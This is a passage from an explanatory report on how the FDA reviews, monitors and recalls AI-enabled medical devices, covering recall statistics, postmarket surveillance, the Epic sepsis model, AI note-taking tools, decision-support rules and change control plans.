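Other research suggests that hardware accounts for only some of the problems with AI devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Software design was responsible for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls among other 510(k) devices. A fault in software design is not necessarily a fault in the AI model, however, and makers were still investigating another 23% of the recalls. Li and colleagues did find signs of hardware faults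 when they used their language model to reclassify reports of problems with AI devices. Makers had often filed a problem as a poor-quality image when the description pointed to a broken part, mainly in the probes of one ultrasound system.

Li and colleagues also provide perhaps the best evidence in favour of clinical testing. They looked at how soon each device had its first adverse event report (a report to the FDA of an injury, death or malfunction). Devices with clinical testing had 0.43 times the hazard of a first report (0.24 to 0.75), after adjustment for hardware changes. But they call the analysis exploratory, and the language model correctly identified whether a summary mentioned clinical testing only 81% of the time.

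Even the number of recalled AI devices is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found 60, while Ren and colleagues reported 43. Lee's team used a list that was 47 devices longer and searched about three months later, but that probably explains only a few of the 17 additional recalled devices. The rest may reflect different views of what counts as a recall. Windecker and colleagues, whose count Ren's team used, contrast recalled devices with those "available for clinical use", as though every recall took a device off the market, so they may have missed recalls that only corrected a device.

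### Why most serious recalls involve 510(k) devices

A much-cited statistic about medical devices in general seems to be stronger evidence against 510(k) clearance. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Kramer and colleagues report that 80 of them (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance and eight involved devices exempt from review. That leaves at most 25 that involved devices with premarket approval (PMA).

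But 510(k) devices would dominate any list of recalls, simply because there are so many of them. A government audit counted 13,541 submissions for 510(k) clearance between 2003 and 2007, and only 217 original applications for PMA. Suppose that every submission was equally likely to lead to a serious recall, whatever its route. Of the 105 recalls of devices that were not exempt, the number involving PMA devices would then be about:

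**105 × 217 ÷ (13,541 + 217) ≈ 1.7**

If even a dozen of the remaining 25 recalls involved PMA devices, that would be seven times as many as expected. The 71% figure is therefore consistent with the average PMA device being considerably more likely to have a serious recall than the average 510(k) device, although people quote it as evidence that 510(k) devices are more dangerous.

This calculation is rough because the dates do not match exactly and some of the recalled devices were older. The result also depends on what counts as a device. Makers of PMA devices file supplements to change an approved product, and the audit counted 784 of these. If each supplement counts as a separate device, the expected number of PMA recalls rises from 1.7 to about 7, and a dozen looks less remarkable.

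*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices with FDA premarket approval and their 10,766 supplements, which are filings for changes to an approved device. That is about 29 supplements per device, and devices with more supplements were more prone to recalls. The FDA records a recall under the original device even if a supplement introduced the fault, as happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart.

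*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of these problems. It covers every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, counts supplements as part of the original device, and follows each device until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
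| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

When time on the market is taken into account, PMA devices had 2.74 times the hazard of a recall that 510(k) devices had (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 times the hazard of a Class I recall (4.39 to 12.13). Yet about 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k).

The same reversal appears among cardiovascular devices. According to ACC's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024), 71% of the cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022 had 510(k) clearance. In Dubin's data, which cover a somewhat different period, 1.8% of cardiovascular devices with 510(k) clearance had a Class I recall, compared with 9.6% of those with PMA.

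PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA more often orders further studies of them after approval, so their recall rates don't show that stricter review makes devices worse. To measure what PMA achieves, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes.

Recall rates also differ between fields for reasons that have little to do with the regulatory route. In Dubin's data, makers recalled 16.1% of radiology devices and 2.6% of physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2%. A fair study would therefore compare AI devices with other radiology devices of the same age, which neither Lee's team nor Ren's attempted.

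### Does stronger evidence predict fewer recalls?

Another approach is to look only at PMA devices and ask whether those with better studies had fewer recalls. The studies vary enough in quality to make this comparison possible. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* examines 88 devices that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023 based on a pivotal study, the main study behind an application. Only 33 of them had a concurrent control group for every comparison, meaning patients who received a different treatment over the same period. Most of the others were compared at least partly with past patients or a preset target.

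Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, followed 193 devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026) reports the results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

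Class I recalls did vary with the design of the pivotal study. They affected 33.3% of devices whose study had a single group of patients and no controls, 12.4% of those with non-concurrent controls, and 6.3% of those with a concurrent control group. We would expect this pattern if better studies catch bad devices. But it rests on just 20 devices, and the researchers tested many characteristics, so one result at this level (P = 0.03) could be chance. They found no other significant link between pivotal study features and Class I recalls.

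Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval (40.0%) than among other devices (22.6%). Presumably this is because the FDA requires studies of devices it is already worried about, and because people are more likely to notice faults in a device under study.

Mooghali and colleagues attributed 71.7% of the recalls to causes that existed before approval, most often a design fault. The pivotal studies had missed these causes. They typically followed patients for six to nine months, so even a well-run study would not detect that an implant breaks after two years.

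### What a recall rate measures

Every study above treats recalls as a sign of faults, but a recall also requires that someone notice and report the problem and that the maker then decide to act. How likely anyone is to notice depends on how many units are in use.

Suppose two companies each sell 100 models of AI device. Company A tests its products well, and 10 of its models have a serious fault. Company B tests little, and 20 of its models have one. Company A is larger, with 200 units of each model in hospitals to B's 20. Each unit of a faulty model has a 1% chance per year of producing a report that reveals the fault. For a faulty model with n units, the chance of at least one such report in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 87% for A and 18% for B. A recalls nine out of ten faulty models that it learns about. B recalls half and fixes the others in a routine update that it does not call a recall.

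| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious fault, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Units in use per model | 200 | 20 |
| Chance that a fault comes to light within a year | 87% | 18% |
| Share of known faults that lead to a recall | 90% | 50% |
| Recalls in the first year | about 8 | about 2 |

Company B has twice as many faulty models as Company A but about a quarter as many recalls. A researcher with only the recall figures would calculate that A's devices had 4.6 times the odds of a recall, and might wonder whether investors had pushed A to launch too early. Lee's figure of 5.9 for public companies could have arisen similarly. Public companies probably sell more of each device, and the study did not adjust for sales, though their devices may also be worse.

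All these distortions occur in practice. Before Medtronic recalled the Sprint Fidelis in 2007, three years after its approval, the FDA had received 679 reports about it without identifying the problem. According to Kramer and colleagues, this was partly because the reports varied in quality and were hard to pick out among so many others. Reporting has remained poor. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new study that found the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate or late information, so official figures left out at least 12,000 adverse events.

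Some dangerous products are never recalled. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilization implant that Bayer withdrew from the market without a recall after serious safety concerns. Software problems are even more likely to be missing from recall data, because a company can often correct a program remotely. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that makers did not label as recalls. Such updates may be one reason software-only devices seem so much safer than scanners in Ren's data.

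The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. If untested devices come mainly from small companies with few customers, recall figures will make them look safer than they are, and the studies will understate the benefit of testing. If untested devices are mainly scanners that big companies sell in large numbers, the studies will overstate that benefit.

### What testing before sale could prevent

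The data allow a rough estimate of the most recalls that clinical studies could prevent. In Ren's sample, makers had recalled 30 of the 398 devices without a reported clinical study. If studies had lowered the recall rate of those devices to the 2.6% of the others, makers would have recalled about ten. That is 20 fewer recalls, or one prevented for every 20 studies. The adjusted estimates put the hazard of recall for these devices only about a third higher than for the others, so preventing one recall would take about 50 studies.

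Whether that is worthwhile depends on the recall. Fifty studies would be a lot of work to prevent a mislabelled screen, but they might be worth it if the fault would have led thousands of hospitals to misread scans. The recalls in Lee's data covered about 1.8 million units, though the average size of a recall is of little use here because a few enormous ones dominate it. A regulator would do better to require studies where a hidden error could harm many patients than to require them for every device.

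The kind of fault also affects how easily a maker can find it in a study. Most of the AI recall events that Lee and colleagues counted involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a maker can look for by comparing the device's output with a known answer. Makers recalled 3.4% of AI devices within a year of clearance, and many faults that ordinary users find within months should also show up in a study of a few hundred patients at several hospitals. A retrospective study would miss some of them, because stored scans don't show, for example, that a radiographer skips a step when the department is busy. In Ren's data, the most frequently reported problems with AI devices concerned how people used them, and makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports.

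Lee and colleagues propose either prospective testing before clearance or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Their results make both reasonable to try, particularly for software whose errors a doctor is unlikely to notice, but do not show how many recalls either would prevent. To estimate that number, someone would need to record how many units of each device are in use and how often each device makes errors, then compare similar devices that faced different requirements.

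Premarket testing is less useful for finding faults that are rare or slow to appear. Half of the recalls in Mooghali's study came more than 2.6 years after approval, although the devices had passed the FDA's strictest review. Unless makers test a device for years before selling it, evidence of these faults has to come from devices already in use.

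## Postmarket surveillance and recall of medical devices

How long a faulty device goes on doing harm depends on several delays. Someone has to notice the failure and report it, the maker or the FDA has to recognize a pattern, and the maker has to reach every affected unit. In the United States this process relies mostly on reports that people send in after something has gone wrong. The FDA has acknowledged that these reports are often late, incomplete or missing, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

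### Who has to report a failure

The duty to report depends on who learns of the failure and how serious it was.

| Who learns of it | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA, for certain malfunctions |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |
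| Doctor's office or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

If an infusion pump stops and a nurse replaces it before the patient is harmed, the hospital does not have to tell anyone. Yet reports of near misses like this could alert regulators to a fault without a patient having to be hurt first.

Federal regulations give manufacturers 30 calendar days to report an event, or five working days if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days. These periods start only when the organization learns of the event, so they do not limit how long a fault can go unnoticed.

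Most of the burden of reporting falls on the manufacturer, which also has the most to lose from a report. Some manufacturers don't comply. In 2023 an FDA inspector visited the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and learned that the blanket had overheated and burned people. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December. The inspection revealed burns that the reporting system had missed, but the FDA can inspect only a small part of the industry at a time.

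The FDA itself has also kept reports of device failures from the public. Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* describes how the agency closed a program that had hidden these reports, and released millions of reports dating from 1999 to 2019.

### What the FDA can learn from MAUDE

The FDA publishes edited versions of the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year. Reviewing three million reports at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 140 people. With that many reports, reviewers can easily overlook a few vaguely worded ones about one model.

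Outsiders have also had trouble searching the database. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction*, note that MAUDE covers only the past ten years, returns at most 500 records per search, and often has blanks in the fields people search by.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and said the system would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The changeover may have taken longer, since The Capitol Forum was still using MAUDE in mid-July for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026). In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the new system to offer device reports going back to 1986, with charts and comparisons between products, and notes that the duty to report has not changed.

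Better search tools should help researchers and lawyers find patterns sooner, but they can't show how many devices are in use or how often people use them. Without one of these figures, a high number of reports may only mean that a device is popular or that its maker reports problems conscientiously.

### Who decides on a recall

A manufacturer that removes or corrects a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. This deadline does not limit how long the manufacturer can take to decide whether to start.

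GAO examined 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In 3,788 of them (96%), the manufacturer had identified the problem. The FDA identified the problem in 145 cases, about 29 a year, formally requested one more recall, and ordered none. Congress gave the FDA the power to order device recalls in 1990, and the agency has used it four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The last order was in 1992.

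To order a recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. It can then tell the maker to stop distributing the device and to warn hospitals and health professionals. It can require a recall only after offering the maker a hearing. FDA officials told GAO that this process takes a lot of time and staff.

A regulator's power can work without being used if companies comply to avoid it. In *Recalls*, Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025) write from their experience as lawyers that manufacturers usually reach an agreement with the FDA when it asks for something, partly because the agency can issue its own press release. GAO's figures can't show how often this pressure works, because the 3,934 recalls it counted leave out cases where a company knew about a dangerous fault and did nothing.

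One case from the GAO audit shows how slow a voluntary process can be even after the FDA intervenes. A silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about reports of the problem, and the maker issued a safety notice two days later. That September, the FDA classified the recall as Class I, the most serious category. But the maker did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints dating back to March 2020, some involving brain injury or death. The recall was still open in July 2025.

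### From the first notice to the end of a recall

The FDA classifies a recall by severity only after the recall has begun. Of the recalls GAO examined, 350 (9%) were Class I, the most serious class, and most of the rest were Class II. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 working days to classify a Class I recall, down from 45 in 2020. Hospitals may therefore have a recall notice for six weeks before they learn how serious the FDA considers the problem.

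A pilot program that began in November 2024 is meant to shorten this wait. For some types of device, the FDA now publishes an early alert when a recall looks potentially high-risk, without waiting to classify it. In one example, it alerted the public three working days after the recall started. The agency has since widened the pilot, according to ECRI's *FDA expanded its early alert pilot communication program for medical devices*. (ECRI is a nonprofit that works on patient safety.)

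The manufacturer decides whom to contact and what to tell them. The FDA reviews this plan but can require changes only if it orders the recall itself. Officials described cases in which they wanted a company to contact patients directly, but the company thought telling their doctors was enough. In another case, a company proposed rewriting the instructions for a device that the FDA wanted removed. The company yielded after several conferences.

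Next, the FDA is supposed to check that the recall is working. Manufacturers send it status reports on how many customers have responded and how many units have been returned. FDA staff can also call or visit hospitals to see whether the notice arrived and anyone acted on it. Officials told GAO that they often skip both the status reports and the visits because they have too few people. They concentrate on Class I recalls and the early stages of the process.

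A recall officially ends when the FDA terminates it, having concluded that the maker made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. FDA policy gives the agency three months to terminate a recall after the maker has finished its work. The FDA took longer than that for 74% of the recalls it had terminated. In an earlier GAO audit, the figure was 51% for 2005 to 2009.

| Recall class | Average working days from start to termination | Average working days from the maker's completion to termination |
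|---|---|---|
| Class I | 632 | 263 |
| Class II | 479 | 269 |
| Class III | 396 | 248 |

A year has about 250 working days, so the average Class I recall in the table took about two and a half years, including a year after the maker said it had finished the recall. The table covers only the 1,408 recalls that the FDA had terminated. Another 2,433 were still in progress, so the final averages will probably be higher.

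A recall may stay open long after the maker has fixed every unit. The delay can then harm patients by leading them to avoid a device that is now safe. But until the FDA checks, nobody outside the company has confirmed that the fix worked.

After a reorganization in October 2024, the FDA tried to hire three more recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the effort. GAO's data end before the large staff cuts of 2025, which Newberger and colleagues reasonably assume made matters worse. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, work out how many recall staff the FDA needs and whether the FDA should have authority over manufacturers' recall plans. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second. GAO lists both as open.

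### The Philips breathing machines

Senators requested the GAO audit because of a recall of breathing machines from Philips Respironics. Most were CPAP machines, which keep a sleeping person's airway open with a steady flow of air. The recalled machines contained an industrial foam that could break down and release toxic material into the user's lungs.

ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the FDA had received hundreds of complaints about the machines over many years. Philips had received thousands more and did not pass them on. It began a recall in 2021, but some patients did not hear about it for months or years and kept using their machines while the company's own tests showed that the foam gave off dangerous compounds. According to GAO, the machine left the market in 2024.

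Philips has said that the foam caused "no appreciable harm". The company agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits from thousands of users, without admitting fault, and promised the Justice Department that it would hire an independent safety monitor and accept regular inspections. The FDA has said that it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns. Hundreds of earlier complaints make that hard to believe, unless the agency had them and nobody recognized what they meant, which is quite possible when millions of reports arrive every year.

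The thousands of missing complaints could have made the pattern much easier to see. They also show that a duty to report is weak when it depends on the company's honesty. The FDA cannot tell from its database which complaints a company has withheld, so it has to find them through inspections, lawsuits or whistleblowers.

It is still impossible to tell from the reports how many people the machines harmed. The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with them since 2021. Suppose that two million people used the machines and that 1% of people of their age and health die each year anyway. About 20,000 users would die every year even if the foam were harmless, so 500 reports over several years could be consistent with foam that killed hundreds of people or nobody. Most people also had no reason to connect a death with the foam until the recall was in the news, so the number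 of reports depends partly on publicity.

### Counting patients as well as failures

Measuring harm better requires a record of everyone who received a device, including those with no problems. The Australian joint replacement registry, whose data revealed problems with the ASR hip, is one such record, but most devices have no registry.

The FDA can require a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale, either as a condition of premarket approval (PMA) or later, for certain devices whose failure could seriously harm patients. Because the study follows a known group of patients, it produces a failure rate and not just a number of complaints. But the study takes years and the device stays on sale in the meantime, so the manufacturer loses little by enrolling patients slowly.

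A unique device identifier is a code on a device's label that gives the maker and model, and usually the batch or serial number. If hospitals recorded it in each patient's file, researchers could count how many people had any given model and compare their health with that of other patients. Hospitals could also find the affected patients quickly after a recall. MAUDE lets users search by identifier, but the search finds only reports in which the person filing entered one.

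One of the articles that GAO reviewed described recall letters that went to the wrong person. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told ProPublica that recall notices still go out by fax. A bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would require an electronic format for recall alerts, so that companies, hospitals and doctors could share them more easily.

The FDA also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report problems through a secure website (FDA, 2026). Working closely with a few hundred sites probably produces better reports than waiting for thousands of hospitals to volunteer them. But MedSun still depends on staff noticing that something went wrong.

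### Why AI errors leave so few reports

Suppose a program checks brain scans for bleeding and misses one bleed in twenty. A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have a bleed, so it misses 25. A radiologist reads the same scans and catches most of those 25, so those patients come to no harm. The program ran normally, so staff see no malfunction either. If the radiologist also misses a bleed and the patient dies, the hospital will probably attribute the death to the bleed. The hospital may well file no reports about the program that year.

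A hospital's duty to report covers deaths and serious injuries, but an AI device can become less reliable without an obvious case of either, so even a conscientious hospital might find nothing it has to report. The device may lose accuracy gradually (known as drift) or work less well on the hospital's patients than on those in the maker's tests.

Staff at the bedside can't tell whether some kinds of AI are right. If a program warns that a patient will soon develop a dangerous infection, a nurse may start treatment early. If the patient then stays well, either the warning was false or the treatment worked. Staff can't tell which from one patient, though comparing many patients might show it.

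Human review offers less protection here than it seems to. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, made this point about X-rays at a conference, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can have a clinician quickly glance at every image and still not know how often its reviewers catch serious errors. A clinician who has come to trust the program may also miss what it misses.

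AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* gives some of the few available figures. ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected care. These are shares of respondents, not error rates. They may be too high if people who had seen an error were more likely to answer, but they also leave out errors that no one noticed.

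ECRI now invites hospitals and clinicians to report AI errors and near misses to its network. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever sent them. This gives hospitals a place to report errors that caused no obvious injury, but reporting is voluntary, and there is still no count of total uses from which to calculate an error rate.

In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry groups and the device maker Olympus argue that existing rules are enough and that manufacturers should monitor AI through the quality systems they already run, which cover customer feedback, complaints and faulty products. This would avoid a second set of paperwork, and a company could choose to measure accuracy within such a system. But a process that relies on complaints will miss errors that users cannot see.

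### What the FDA has asked ECRI to build

Active monitoring means regularly comparing a device's outputs with the right answers instead of waiting for complaints. In early December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

Yesil (2026) describes the plan most fully in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. ECRI will form a group of American hospitals, analyze 12 months of data on AI devices in use there, and publish the results in evaluation reports and on public dashboards. The aim is to catch drift and poor integration with hospital systems before they harm patients.

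Such a system would need data from several hospitals to detect a problem quickly. Suppose the brain-scan program's accuracy falls after an update, so that it catches 90% of bleeds instead of 95%. A hospital with 500 bleeds a year sees about 42 a month. With so few cases, the monthly figure has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a five-point drop could easily be due to chance. Twenty such hospitals would see about 833 bleeds a month, which reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points and would make the drop clear within a month.

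Pooled figures would be less useful for detecting a local fault. If one hospital buys a new scanner whose images the program reads less accurately, the extra misses will barely change the average across twenty hospitals, so each hospital also needs to monitor its own results. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each scan. If a radiologist does this after seeing the program's output, monitoring will miss any errors that the program and the radiologist share.

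Researchers are still developing methods for monitoring AI medical devices on the market. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on how to detect changes in the data a device receives, monitor its outputs, and find out why its performance changes.

ECRI has not yet delivered any of this. It is still recruiting hospitals, and Yesil reports that it will continue until March 2027. If ECRI collects the 12 months of data after that, it will not have a full year's results until spring 2028. In November, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He described the task as helping to develop a way to evaluate AI devices, which is more modest than the nationwide, real-time system Yesil describes. Hospitals that volunteer may have better data and more careful staff than other hospitals, so the devices could look safer than they are elsewhere.

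Effective surveillance needs a count of how often a device is used, a duty to report problems, staff to read the reports and the power to act on them. The ECRI project could supply the count at participating hospitals, because software can record every use. Public descriptions of the contract mention no new duties for manufacturers, no additional recall staff at the FDA and no new powers. If a dashboard showed that a program had started to miss twice as many bleeds, its maker would still normally decide whether to correct it.

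A hospital can act sooner because it can switch the program off. Health Data Management advises hospitals to decide in advance who may override a device, who may suspend it across a whole unit, and who can declare it safe to use again.

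## Clinical software that escapes or outgrows clearance

Some of the software that influences treatment in American hospitals has never been through premarket review, either because Congress exempted it or because its maker treated it as exempt. Other software passes review and then changes, so after a few updates doctors are using something the FDA never examined. Language models worsen both problems because one model can do many tasks and its supplier can replace it at any time.

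### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its record system to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, although the FDA had not reviewed it and outsiders had published little about its accuracy.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They took 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, identified the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis, and checked which patients the model had flagged beforehand. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis,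 so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Doctors had already spotted many of the patients the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays in which it raised an alert.

Epic had reported much better results. A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's figures ranged from 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to choose a threshold that suits them. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused even more false alarms, and changing the threshold doesn't make the model better at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't.

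Part of the gap probably came from how Epic defined the start of sepsis. Its definition relied on billing codes and when doctors began treatment, and the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) supports this explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with data from the whole hospital stay, 62% with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

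In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These corrections were sensible, but they came after years of use and because one hospital's researchers had the data and time to check the model. Premarket review of such a product was feasible, as the FDA showed in 2024 when it authorized another company's sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

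### AI note-taking tools

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. Doctors were eager for them because paperwork takes up so much of their day. When the Permanente Medical Group in California introduced one in late 2023, 3,442 of its physicians used it in about 300,000 visits within ten weeks. After a little over a year, the total was more than 2.5 million visits. Physicians' use of AI of all kinds has also grown nationally. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their work, roughly double the share in 2023.

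The Permanente group's early checks found that the notes were good overall but occasionally contained serious mistakes. In one case, a doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft recorded that the doctor had performed it.

Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for a company that makes such a tool, measured error rates more systematically. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes against consultation transcripts. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. At that rate, about one in five 30-sentence notes would contain a serious invention. The notes also left out 3.45% of the material they should have included. The researchers used an older model and pooled several ways of prompting it, some deliberately experimental, so the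 best current tools probably do better.

These are also errors in drafts, which the doctor is supposed to correct before signing. Nobody knows how many errors doctors miss across millions of visits, and omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Any missed error stays in the patient's record, where another doctor may rely on it months later without knowing that software wrote it.

Most of these tools nevertheless fall outside device law, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A tool that only writes down what happened has no such stated purpose, and in 2016 Congress expressly excluded administrative software and many functions of electronic health records. The exclusion depends on what the product is for, regardless of its accuracy. A scribe can therefore lose the exclusion through an ordinary update. If it starts to suggest a diagnosis the doctor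 did not mention, it becomes decision support, and a different test applies.

### Where the FDA draws the line on decision support

The same 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart trace,
- it displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or general medical knowledge,
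- it supports a health professional's decision and does not address the patient directly, and
- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Under the 2022 version, it treated software that offered a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Now it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A program that reads a patient's test results, recommends the one suitable drug and shows the guideline behind its advice can therefore go on sale without review.

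Software that supports urgent decisions still counts as a device, because a professional with minutes to act has no time to examine its reasoning. By this logic, a sepsis alarm is a device. The FDA had already listed such alarms as devices in 2022, when Epic's model was running in hundreds of hospitals.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to language models. They can produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, and a doctor who reads it may feel able to judge the advice even if the justification has little to do with how the model arrived at it. The safeguard depends on the doctor's judgment, so it weakens as the software becomes more persuasive.

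### Changes that the FDA authorizes in advance

The maker of a cleared device must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each retraining, this could mean a submission every few months. A predetermined change control plan avoids that by specifying in advance which changes the maker may make and how it must test them. The FDA authorized such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

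According to the American Hospital Association's *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI*, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company that sells a program for finding bleeds on brain scans wants it to work with new brands of scanner as hospitals buy them.

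1. In its original submission, the company describes the change. It will retrain the program on scans from additional brands, and the program's purpose will stay the same.
2. It commits to a test. Each new version must read 1,000 scans that the company never used in training, catch at least 95% of the bleeds overall and at least 93% on every brand, and raise no more false alarms than the current version.
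3. It assesses what could go wrong, for instance that the program gets better on new scanners and worse on old ones, and explains how the test would reveal this.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorizes both.
5. A year later the company retrains the program. The new version catches 96% of bleeds overall but only 90% on one older brand, so the company cannot release it under the plan.
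6. The company corrects the problem, the next version passes, and the company releases it with updated instructions and no new submission.

If the company also wanted the program to detect tumours, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan does not cover a new purpose.

Such plans also limit drift along chains of predicates. A company that cites the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with later versions released under the plan.

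The test becomes less reliable with repeated use, though. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new scans for each one. No plan can cover a change that nobody foresaw, which is a serious limitation for a product built on another company's language model.

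### How a language-model product passed

The FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language model, through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes what the agency had accepted as conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside, under a clinician's supervision. (Innolitics is a consulting firm that helps companies get AI devices cleared.)

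Insulin dosing shows how this kind of design works. A doctor sets a rule, such as "add two units if the morning reading is above 130 three days in a row". The language model collects the patient's readings and puts the instructions into plain words. Ordinary software applies the rule, so nothing the patient types can make the model set the dose.

The design also suits the 510(k) process. A maker can compare the fixed protocol with an older product's and test how often the model makes errors in conversation, such as recording "fifteen" as "fifty". A chatbot that worked out its own treatment advice would have no obvious predicate and an almost unlimited range of behaviour to test.

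UpDoc is therefore a precedent for narrow products and gives little indication of how the FDA would treat a broad one. But later applicants may cite it as a predicate and give the language model slightly more to do each time. Software could then drift as surgical mesh did, but much faster.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

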